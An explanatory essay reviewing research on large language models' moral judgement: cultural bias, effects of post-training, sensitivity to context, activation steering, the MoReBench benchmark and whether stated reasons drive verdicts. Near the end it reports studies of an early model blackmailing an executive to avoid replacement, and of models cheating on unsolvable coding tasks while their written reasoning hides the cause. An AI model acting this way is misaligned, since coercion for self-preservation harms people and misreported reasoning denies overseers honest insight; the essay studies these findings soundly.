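Some newer models know more about cultural differences than older ones did. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores for various countries and moral topics with two international surveys. For many older or smaller models, the correlations were near zero or negative. For Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, they were 0.44 and 0.57, and GPT-4o also did much better than the early models. Size alone did not explain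 the difference, since the far larger Llama 2 had correlations of −0.33 and −0.60. The higher correlations may partly reflect knowledge of which acts people in most countries condemn more strongly, rather than knowledge of how countries differ.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asks whether models represent human values or are "merely averaging across them". He had open-weight models answer a moral questionnaire as people from 19 cultural backgrounds, and concludes that models make moral views look more uniform than they are. But the models failed in different ways, and averaging describes Llama 3.1 8B better than Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama made the cultures too similar, as averaging would. Mistral's answers were more spread out but consistently displaced from people's. Qwen's answers differed significantly between cultures on 34 of 36 questions and were the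 closest to people's overall.

### Members of a group and outsiders

If models learn about life from text, it matters who wrote the text. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models portray social groups as their members do or as outsiders imagine them. They asked 3,200 people open-ended questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability, answered for themselves, and other people answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers also had four models, including GPT-4, answer as members of each group.

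They then used software to measure how similar the answers were in meaning, and checked whether each model's answer was closer to one by a member of the group or one by an outsider. They used six measures in all, which gave 24 comparisons for each group, six per model, on the question about what life is like. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of the 24 when they answered as people with impaired vision, in 16 as non-binary people, and in 23 as white people. The models did not show this tendency when judging whether a message was offensive, a task where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

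One model, asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances". A sighted person might well imagine that blind people approach politics this way, but a blind person with views on border policy would presumably give them without mentioning their eyesight.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by noting that text on the web seldom identifies its author's social group, and that passages mentioning a group are often written by people outside it. A blind woman who complains online about her landlord has no reason to add that she is blind. A model can learn from her complaint, but it can't learn that a blind person wrote it. When someone asks the model to speak as a blind person, it draws on text that mentions blindness, much of it written by people who can see.

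When the researchers replaced a label such as "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers often came closer to what Black participants had written, though they still didn't match. This suggests that the training text contains more of people's own experience than a model shows when given only a group label, so the text may be less one-sided than the models' portraits of blind or non-binary people imply.

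The models in this experiment date from 2023, and the questions were mostly about experience and opinion, not right and wrong. But the result still matters, because first-hand accounts can make up for not having lived a human life only if the model uses them when they are relevant. A model that portrays blindness as sighted people imagine it might treat a blind woman as pitiable when she asks whether her friends were rude to order for her.

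### What post-training changes

Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing disagreement, so post-training is the most likely cause of fixed verdicts. Jang and colleagues compared chat models from three families with their base models, which have had only pretraining. In every family, the chat version was worse at producing a requested split. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage, the distance from the requested split was 0.24 after pretraining and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over the three stages of post-training. Further training Qwen 2.5 on text that did not teach it to follow instructions had no such effect. The base models were also unreliable, so post-training made an existing weakness worse.

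Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three base models and their post-trained chat versions on 59 survey questions about economic issues. When the models answered as individual Americans, all three base models came closer to the real spread of opinion than their chat versions did. The chat versions were generally better when asked to estimate the spread, but they also roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. The researchers suggest that post-training turns a model that can write as many different people into a single assistant character, which then has to imitate everyone else.

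A 60 per cent majority can also grow during training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied the share of training answers that came from each group's majority view, in steps of 10 percentage points. They then counted how many of a model's answers matched each group. If the first group supplied a share *p* of the training answers, with *p* above 0.5, the amplification is

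*n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂) − *p*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of the model's answers that match the first and second groups. Suppose 60 per cent of the training answers are Democratic, and the model then gives 80 Democratic answers and 20 Republican ones. The amplification is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

Liu and colleagues tried five sequences of post-training methods, and all of them amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. The effect was smaller when the model reasoned before answering. It was weakest for sequences that ended by rewarding the model's own answers, and stronger for those that ended by showing the model pairs of better and worse answers. So a company could turn a modest majority among its example answers into a near-certainty in the model's answers without intending to favour anyone.

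But post-training does more than make majority answers more likely. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the choices of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Base models predicted these choices slightly better than chat models did, and the gap grew with newer generations of Qwen models. The chat models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often, so post-training had changed which answers were most likely, as well as any effect it had on how decisive the models were. Most of these experiments were not about morality, and the change was largest in tests of language and reasoning. Post-training rewards correct answers, so a model may become less like people partly because it makes fewer of their mistakes.

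Which views a model ends up with depends heavily on the example answers it learns from. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at various points during post-training. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on people's conversations with an older OpenAI model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The Llama model had apparently picked up the older model's habit of not taking sides, which doesn't reflect average human opinion, since most people who care about immigration do take a side. When they trained it on a different collection of answers, which another program had helped to generate, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Later training on preferred and rejected answers changed little, because the two usually expressed much the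 same views.

Companies' post-training also moves models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines cases where a person's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Post-training made a Llama model more likely to allow the preference, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norm. This suggests that post-training does not move all models towards one common average.

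Some companies do not aim for the average. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to exercise good judgement, and does not tell it to agree with the majority. It also asks Claude to be reticent about its own opinions on divisive political questions, so someone who asks about abortion may get a balanced answer that neither side would have given. Anthropic chose this reticence because of how it thinks an adviser should behave towards people who disagree, but a user could mistake it for a lack of convictions.

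A statement of aims doesn't show how a model behaves. In the experiment with Reddit dilemmas, Claude models were slightly further from people's verdicts than OpenAI's models. But those were earlier models, and the gap doesn't show whether the Claude models departed from popular opinion for good reasons. Testing that would require cases where most people change their minds on reflection.

### Which version of the claim survives?

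The claim that models always give the majority's verdict comes closest to describing how chat models behave, though it is too strong. They often give one answer where people are divided, and on everyday quarrels that answer is usually a popular one. The claim fails where developers have made models more cautious or stricter than people, as with abusive relationships and unpaid fares. The model's verdict also comes from a mixture of mostly Western views and a company's decisions, so there may be no population that holds it.

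An ideal text predictor would reproduce the split, but chat models do this badly. They are better at reporting it, at least for Americans. Knowing the split is useful and hardly a fault, because a person who knows that 60 per cent of people would approve of the father can still think carefully about whether those people are right.

None of this supports the idea that models fall back on popular opinion because they have not lived. Neither a base model nor the chat model that developers make from it has lived a human life, yet the base model is better at reproducing the range of people's opinions. Vallor could reply that a being with no life of its own has nothing to help it resist what its training favours. That may explain why companies can change a model's opinions so easily, but it doesn't explain why the model ends up with those particular opinions. Upbringing also shapes people's opinions,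 and many people never resist its influence.

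## Do models respond to context as people do?

A model may give the popular verdict on a case and still fail to adjust it as people would when a detail changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes research on this flexibility from older attempts to predict people's average verdicts. Particularists would expect a system that relies on rules of thumb to fail first at making these adjustments.

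### Small changes that alter the meaning

Schröder and colleagues changed a man's reason for cutting off an elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him", and altered 29 other acts in similar ways. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original acts or the altered ones from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They also asked four models about each act ten times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on people's answers in psychological experiments.

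All four models' ratings of the original acts correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.97 or above. On the altered acts, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. GPT-4o-mini often gave the new act nearly the same rating as the old one, as these mean ratings show:

| Original act | Altered act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
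| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running on the marathon course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | Finding a briefcase and looking for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

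Across all 30 acts, people's mean ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by only 0.42. GPT-4o-mini even rated a runner's running the race as wrong. Schröder and colleagues had warned both the people and the models that some acts would seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors, so it is less likely that GPT-4o-mini simply mistook "shave" for a typing error.

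Some of the altered acts are poor tests of moral judgement, though. People have no settled view about acts such as rescuing trees from kittens, and may have rated them closer to zero because they were puzzled. Some participants also seem to have read what they expected to read, since people on average approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, at 1.76. The acts involving prisoners and the marathon are better tests, because both versions of each describe something people do.

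The four models also differed from one another. Llama's ratings moved by 1.18 points on average and Centaur's by 1.25, more than half as far as people's. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Schröder and colleagues could not show that either model's old and new ratings were more alike than people's, but in a further test they found that both models responded to the changes differently from people. Centaur's extra training on human answers made almost no difference.

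Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models do not simulate human psychology, but 30 sentences and four models are limited evidence for such a broad claim. With so few sentences, a measured correlation of 0.64 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Their experiment does show that a model can match human judgements almost perfectly on familiar sentences but poorly when a word or two changes.

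### Changes that should make no difference

Models also make the opposite mistake of changing their verdict when only the form of the question changes. Oh and Demberg found this when they relabelled the two cases in a dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer cite *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), as evidence that a prompt's layout affects moral answers, and Bonagiri and colleagues (2024) as evidence that paraphrasing does too. *Discerning What Matters* reports that Albrecht and colleagues (2022) reversed models' verdicts by rewording cases without altering their moral content.

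*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, describes a similar weakness on the Defining Issues Test, which measures how much someone relies on moral principles when reasoning. Models can score well on it, but their scores drop substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt. The review takes this as a sign that models match the form of good answers rather than reason from principles. That explanation seems likely when the prompt changes. Lower scores in another language are harder to interpret, because a model that has read less Hindi than English may understand the question less well in Hindi.

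Researchers can get a steadier figure by asking each question in several formats and averaging the answers, but this doesn't help someone who asks once. Suppose a model is asked whether a father may read his daughter's messages, and it approves 90 per cent of the time when choosing between A and B but 30 per cent of the time when answering yes or no. The advice each parent gets would depend mostly on how they phrased the question, even though the average of 60 per cent looks like a sensible estimate of divided opinion.

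### Breaking a rule for someone close

Sauter and Schirmer tested changes that psychologists knew to affect people's moral judgements. They took dilemmas from an existing collection. In each dilemma, one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". GPT-4o drafted up to three changed versions of each, and the researchers reviewed these by hand, leaving 302 dilemmas.

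In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One changed version spells out the benefits by adding that his death could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another makes the suffering vivid by adding a recording of the hostages' screams. In the third, the hostages are "your family".

The researchers measured how much each change affected a model with the contextual preference shift,

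shift = *p*(breaks the rule in the changed version) − *p*(breaks the rule in the original),

where *p* is the share of a model's answers that choose the rule-breaking action. They put every version to each model 60 times, using three forms of question, two orders for the actions and ten repetitions. In the case of the smuggled medicine, a model that chose smuggling in 12 of 60 answers about the stranger and 21 of 60 about the child would have a shift of 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

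Nearly all 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that seldom broke rules in the original versions shifted about as much as the others, so a model can rarely break rules and still respond to context.

Sauter and Schirmer then gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, most of them Europeans under 35. These people shifted most when the person who needed help was close to them, whereas most models shifted most when the dilemma spelled out the benefits. The average shifts, in percentage points, were:

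| | Benefits spelled out | Vivid suffering | Someone close |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Open-weight models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 only | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |

The figures for models come from 108 dilemmas, so they are not strictly comparable with people's. The order of people's three shifts is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for someone close (5 to 19 points) and for benefits (4 to 13 points) overlap heavily. Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which Sauter and Schirmer suggest may have favoured family and emotion over explicit reasoning about consequences.

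A more basic problem is that the dilemmas address the reader as "you" and offer first-person answers, such as "I kill the leader". A person who reads that "your family" has been kidnapped can imagine their own family, but a model has none and may or may not answer as if it did. It would be fairer to ask the model about somebody else's decision, such as whether a mother may smuggle medicine for her child.

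All three changes also favoured breaking the rule, and the study included no irrelevant changes. A model that leaned towards whichever action the extra words favoured would therefore look sensitive to context, even though it might lean just as far if the extra words were irrelevant.

Models and people differed more on some dilemmas than the averages suggest. In one, a social media company can ban a controversial user to prevent harm. Spelling out the benefits changed people's judgements moderately, but some models went from never banning him to always banning him. In another, soldiers have orders to stand down while civilians are in danger. All three changes had a large effect on people's judgements and almost none on the models'. The researchers suspect that post-training has taught models to follow instructions so strictly that they also obey orders given to characters in a story. If so,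 the models took the danger to civilians into account but gave too much weight to the order.

### Does agreeing on the original case help?

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas is a poor guide to whether its answers will shift as theirs do. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model that agreed on only 35 per cent, came closest to people's pattern of shifts for two of the three changes taken together. For vivid suffering, the rank correlation with people's shifts was 0.61 for OpenHermes 2.5 and 0.11 for GPT-5.1.

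Their own results suggest a weaker conclusion. If we average each model's three rank correlations, the averages correlate at about 0.6 with agreement on the originals across the 22 models. So models that agreed with people on the originals also tended to shift more as people did, though OpenHermes was the most striking exception. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the two kinds of agreement are only "partially decoupled".

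The survey was also too small to show which models matched people's shifts well. Chance alone could give the measured shifts a standard deviation of 11 or 12 points across dilemmas. For spelled-out benefits, the standard deviation was about 11 points, so the ranking of dilemmas by how much they moved people may be mostly noise. Even a model that perfectly predicted how people in general respond would have correlated poorly with that ranking. For vivid suffering and close relationships, the standard deviations were about 15 and 16 points, which leaves more real variation for a model to match. A survey of a few thousand people could settle whether the newer models really shift on different dilemmas than people do.

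### Adjusting a model's sensitivity

Developers can make a model more or less responsive to these changes without retraining it. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for an original dilemma and for its changed version, and subtracted one list from the other. The difference reflects what the change added, for example that the hostages are now family. They averaged the differences over 106 pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which the change had moved the model's answer further. While the model read new dilemmas, they then altered its activations at one layer:

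*h*′ = *h* + α*s*,

where *h* is the original list, *s* is the averaged difference and α sets the strength. (They also rescaled *h*′ so that its overall size stayed the same.) A positive α strengthens the effect of the change and a negative one weakens it.

On 32 dilemmas not used to calculate *s*, the model's shift for someone close rose by about 1.7 points for each unit of α. On this trend, the shift would be 5.8 points with no adjustment, about 14 at the highest α tested and slightly below zero at the lowest. The other two kinds of shift moved in the same way. The adjusted model scored 1 to 3 points lower on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics.

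So a model that has no family can still give a family tie more weight than the people in the survey did. But the adjustment raises that weight in every situation, while people favour their relatives only in some. Most of us would forgive a woman for speeding to get her brother to hospital, but not for giving him a job that somebody else had earned. Sauter and Schirmer tried the method on only one small model, and did not test whether the adjusted model's judgements shifted on the same dilemmas as people's.

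Written instructions are a less reliable way to change how models weigh considerations. According to the abstract that Roth reproduces, Engel and colleagues found that GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction to decide trolley problems by duty rather than outcomes. o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but did not balance duties against outcomes when asked to, although most people do so in everyday life.

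### Finding the facts that matter

In the experiments so far, researchers either told the model what had changed or put the change in a very short text. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, argues that this spares the model the hardest part of moral judgement. Writers of published vignettes use words like "steal" and "lie" that show what is at stake, leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, and end by asking the reader to choose. Readers also assume, as people do in ordinary conversation, that whatever is mentioned is relevant, so they hardly have to search for what matters.

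Kilov and colleagues compared six models with people on 12 published vignettes, then on 12 new ones with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details added. In one of the new vignettes, Ethan visits a home to check whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. There has been rain, and a train goes past. Boxes cover the floors. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to mention it to anyone else. The question is what, if anything, he should do now. The word "neglect" never appears, and an adviser who concentrates on the cat will miss the most important issue, the possible neglect of the children.

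The people and models listed up to five relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, and gave a reason for each. They then recommended what the character should do and listed what further information would be useful. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people compared these answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

The researchers turned the choices into a score, β, for each model. A lay person's answer has a score of zero, and the estimated probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the lay person's is

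1 / (1 + *e*^−β).

The scores and corresponding probabilities for the task of finding the relevant features were as follows. A dash means there was no significant difference from lay people.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
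| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than lay people at weighing the importance of each feature in the new vignettes, with scores of −0.34 and −0.17. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than lay people at identifying what further information was needed, so it sometimes seems to have identified gaps in a story without picking out the details already there.

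The reversal is striking, as Kilov and colleagues say, but the differences are modest. Even Claude's answers would win about four in ten comparisons. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the most thoughtful and persuasive of several human answers they had collected for each vignette. On the new vignettes, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were therefore competitive with the best of a small group of people.

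The researchers also recruited 12 professional moral philosophers for the new vignettes and used answers from nine of them. The judges rated these answers neither better nor worse than lay people's on any of the five tasks. Noticing details such as hungry children may not require philosophical training. Or the judges, who were lay people themselves, may not have recognised a better analysis. In that case their ratings of the models are less informative too, because they may have preferred some answers for their style, which the researchers accept is possible.

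The scores also don't show what the models missed. Claude might have overlooked the children, or listed them alongside the boxes and given both the same importance. It would have been more informative to count how often each person or model mentioned how thin the children were.

### Is the missing life to blame?

Ordinary limits of training explain many of these failures better than the lack of a human life does. People can see that running the course is not cheating without having run a marathon, and can see why it matters whether the prisoners are guilty without having been in prison. GPT-4o-mini apparently relied too much on sentences it had seen before. Llama 3.1's ratings moved nearly three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's, although neither model has lived a human life.

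Three of the models in Sauter and Schirmer's study, Mistral 7B Instruct, Zephyr and OpenHermes, began as the same pretrained model and differ only in post-training. When the dilemmas spelled out the benefits, the rank correlation with people's shifts was 0.17 for Mistral 7B Instruct, 0.54 for Zephyr and 0.52 for OpenHermes. The human figures are noisy, but all three models were compared with the same figures. The difference therefore seems to come from post-training, which did not involve living a human life.

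The recent Llama and DeepSeek models that Sauter and Schirmer tested responded more to context than their predecessors, while the recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded less. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before it answered changed its average shifts by less than 1.5 points. A company may have good reason to make its model less responsive to context, since users can invent desperate situations to get it to break its rules. The other two experiments used older models, the most recent being Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, so the particular mistakes those models made are a poor guide to what later models do.

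Two results fit somewhat better with the idea that experience matters. Most models gave less weight than people to close relationships, as one might expect of systems that have never loved anyone. But DeepSeek's models shifted almost as much as people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and relationships than to benefits. In the other result, a single example from Schröder and colleagues, people gave a lower mean rating to someone who helped a colleague start a car if helping meant missing the start of their own wedding (1.20) rather than a concert (2.90). GPT-4o-mini gave a higher rating in the wedding case (3.84) than in the concert case (2.96). Perhaps its ratings reflected only the size of the sacrifice, while people thought of whoever was waiting at the wedding. Anyone who has been kept waiting on an important day would readily think of them, but a novel could also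 teach this.

Experience seems most useful for noticing what matters in a cluttered scene, but the models that matched the best lay answers had no more of it than the models that didn't. A better test would hide two kinds of decisive fact in equally cluttered stories. Some facts would take only careful reading to notice, such as a date which shows that a debt has already been paid, while others would stand out more to people who had been through something similar, such as a passing mention of a miscarriage. If a model noticed the dates as often as people did but kept missing the miscarriages, its lack of experience might be the reason, since careless reading would have made it miss the dates too.

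## Do models grasp the reasons, or only predict the verdicts?

A model may spot the decisive detail in a cluttered story without grasping why it matters. A teacher can test whether a pupil understands an answer by asking for an explanation. Language models explain their verdicts fluently, but they have been trained on so many explanations that a good one is weak evidence of understanding. Researchers have therefore started to grade models' reasoning point by point, look for concepts inside the models, and check whether the models act on what they say.

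### What does moral understanding consist of?

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes understanding why an act is wrong from knowing that it is wrong. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she imagines a woman who believes that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend told her so. If the friend is right, the woman may know that eating meat is wrong. But she cannot say why, and she would have to ask her friend whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too.

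Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose it is wrong for a man to sell his late mother's piano without asking his sister, because half of it belongs to her. Someone who understands why it is wrong can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that the sale is wrong from the fact that half of the piano is the sister's;
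4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for example if he lets the family's cottage to strangers;
5. give the right reason when she hears only that the sale is wrong;
6. give the right reason in the similar case.

None of these six abilities is a feeling, so researchers can test them all by asking questions. Hills's account is therefore more favourable to language models than Véliz's, which also requires a reason to matter to whoever judges by it.

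Some of the abilities are much easier to fake than others. A model can give the right reason for a familiar verdict by recalling what people usually say about such cases. It could also recall that people usually condemn selling a shared piano, which would be more like taking the friend's word than drawing the conclusion from the facts. The fourth ability is the best test because a researcher can choose a case that shares the reason but little else. For example, two friends own a racing pigeon, and one enters it in a dangerous race without asking the other. The researcher should also include a case without the reason, such as one where the mother left the piano to her son alone. A model that still objects to the sale and mentions the sister's half has not understood its own explanation.

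### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) grades how a model reasons about a moral dilemma, whichever side it takes. It contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 grading criteria. In about three-fifths of the dilemmas, the model advises a person, such as someone wondering whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show affection. In the rest, the model has to decide for itself, for example as a research assistant that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

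The criteria came from 53 experts, most of whom had a doctorate. For each dilemma, one expert listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should do or avoid, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion covers a single point and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). In the meal dilemma, an expert might give a weight of +2 to noticing that the friend may cook the same dish again if the guest praises it.

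Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, then decides which criteria a response meets. It agreed with human experts fairly well, scoring about 76 on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement. The researchers mainly graded models' thinking traces, which are the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The 14 models, all from 2025, met the following shares of the criteria:

| What the criteria ask of the reasoning | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
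|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Sets out its steps clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighs the considerations against one another | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helps someone decide what to do | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoids harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

Of these, weighing considerations against one another is the most relevant to understanding. One dilemma concerns an AI chess tutor whose pupils rely on it too much. If the tutor helps less, they may learn to think for themselves but do worse at an upcoming tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned that too much help hinders learning, but did not use this point when working out its answer. GPT-5-mini treated the conflict between learning and winning as the problem to solve, and suggested adapting the amount of help.

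Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a summary also titled *MoReBench*, conclude that models have learned to follow safety rules without learning to reason soundly. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model can avoid harmful advice by giving hardly any advice, but has to write about two considerations to weigh them. We would therefore expect models to score higher on avoiding harm even if they reasoned well.

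The experts' reasoning did not score very highly either. When the researchers asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, they averaged 0.53 out of 1. A second group, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. The similar scores are good evidence that the test does not reward one side of a dilemma. But if moral philosophers miss so many of the criteria, a model that misses half of them may still be reasoning competently.

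Models also get credit on the test for writing out their reasoning in full. Five model families came in several sizes, and the largest model did not score highest in any of them. After scores were adjusted for response length, it scored highest in four of the five. *MoReBench* suggests that larger models may do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers mostly had to grade summaries of the models' reasoning. Scores on the test also correlated little with scores in mathematics or coding. Handoko and colleagues take this as a sign that moral reasoning is a distinct ability, but it could equally mean that the test partly measures how much a model writes.

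A smaller set of 150 dilemmas tests whether models can reason within a particular moral theory. The models met more of the criteria when they argued as Kantians (65.9 per cent) or utilitarians (64.8 per cent) than as followers of Aristotle (58.0 per cent). Groff and Symons would expect models to struggle with Aristotle. However, Kantian and utilitarian principles are also easier to state, and the researchers suggest that academic writing may contain more of both.

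*MoReBench* mostly tests the second of Hills's abilities, explaining in one's own words. It does not check whether a model would apply the same reasons to another case, because every dilemma has its own criteria.

### Do the stated reasons lead to the verdict?

A model might also write good reasons that played no part in producing its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. All but one asked for verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications. Of the 69, 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, usually by having people rate it. None investigated whether the justifications had produced the verdicts.

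Snoswell and colleagues think this omission matters because a justification is a kind of commitment. If a woman refuses to lend her brother money because he gambles, her family can expect her to lend it once he has stopped, and to refuse a cousin who gambles too. If she gave that reason only because it sounded better than "I don't like him", they can expect neither. Snoswell and colleagues want models to be reasonable in the way we ask of one another. A reasonable model would reach verdicts within the range that reasonable people accept and give adequate reasons for them. It would also treat similar cases alike, which is close to Hills's fourth ability, and make only understandable mistakes.

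One way to test a model's justification is to remove the stated reason and check whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model's verdict is that a man may not sell a piano because his sister owns half of it. The researcher changes the story so that he owns all of it. If the verdict stays the same but the justification is now something else, such as the sister's fond memories, then her half-ownership may not have decided the first verdict. But both reasons may have been sufficient from the start, with only one appearing in the model's answer. To rule this out, the researcher has to remove the reasons one at a time and then together. People would not pass this test every time either, so a human comparison group is essential.

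In *MoReBench*, models whose thinking traces met more of the criteria did not reliably give final answers that met more of them. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after adjusting for length. With only 14 models, neither figure was statistically significant.

Snoswell and colleagues also propose using better tests to train models. Recognising a good argument is usually easier than writing one, so developers could collect examples of good moral reasoning under several theories, train a model to recognise it, and use that model to train others. This might well improve the other models' reasoning, but it would also make that reasoning harder to interpret, because they might have learned only to produce arguments that the grading model scores highly.

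### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their employer, Anthropic, makes. They started with 171 words, including "afraid", "guilty" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back in and recorded the activations. The vector for an emotion is

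*v* = *m* − *m̄*,

where *m* is the average activation for stories about that emotion and *m̄* is the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

The researchers first checked that the vectors did not simply detect emotional words. A message about a dog that had died that morning activated the "sad" vector, although it did not mention sadness. In a message from a user who reported taking a painkiller, they changed only the dose. As the dose rose towards a life-threatening amount, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

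They then tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They paired each of 64 activities with every other and asked the model to choose one from each pair. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and about 15 per cent after the second.

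The vectors also affected misconduct. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs, though the released version rarely does. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. Strengthening "angry" moderately also increased blackmail, but when "angry" was strengthened a lot, the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

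In these experiments, strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. In some of those cases its written reasoning was calm and methodical, with no trace of what had changed its behaviour. This is direct evidence that a model's stated reasons can leave out a cause of what it does.

Sofroniew and colleagues emphasise that the experiments do not show that the model feels anything. The model uses the same vectors to represent other people's emotions, so the "desperate" vector was already active when it read the executive's pleading emails. The vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If the model writes a story about a frightened child, they represent the child's fear, and may return to representing the assistant character's emotions when the story ends. The researchers found no lasting mood in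 the activations, though the model could keep track of one in other ways. The vectors do only part of what fear does, so even a functionalist, who might say that anything which does the job of fear is fear, need not conclude that the model is afraid. Véliz could accept all of the results and still deny that anything matters to the model.

Emotions also differ from moral reasons. The "guilty" vector comes closest to representing a reason, because it makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, poorer customers who spend heavily. But a model could represent anger at exploitation without representing what makes exploitation wrong. To test for Hills's third ability inside the model, researchers would have to find its representation of a reason, for example that the piano is partly someone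 else's. They could then weaken that representation, as Sauter and Schirmer adjusted a model's response to close relationships, and see whether the verdict and the explanation change together. If only the explanation changed, the reason probably played no part in the verdict.

### Saying that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

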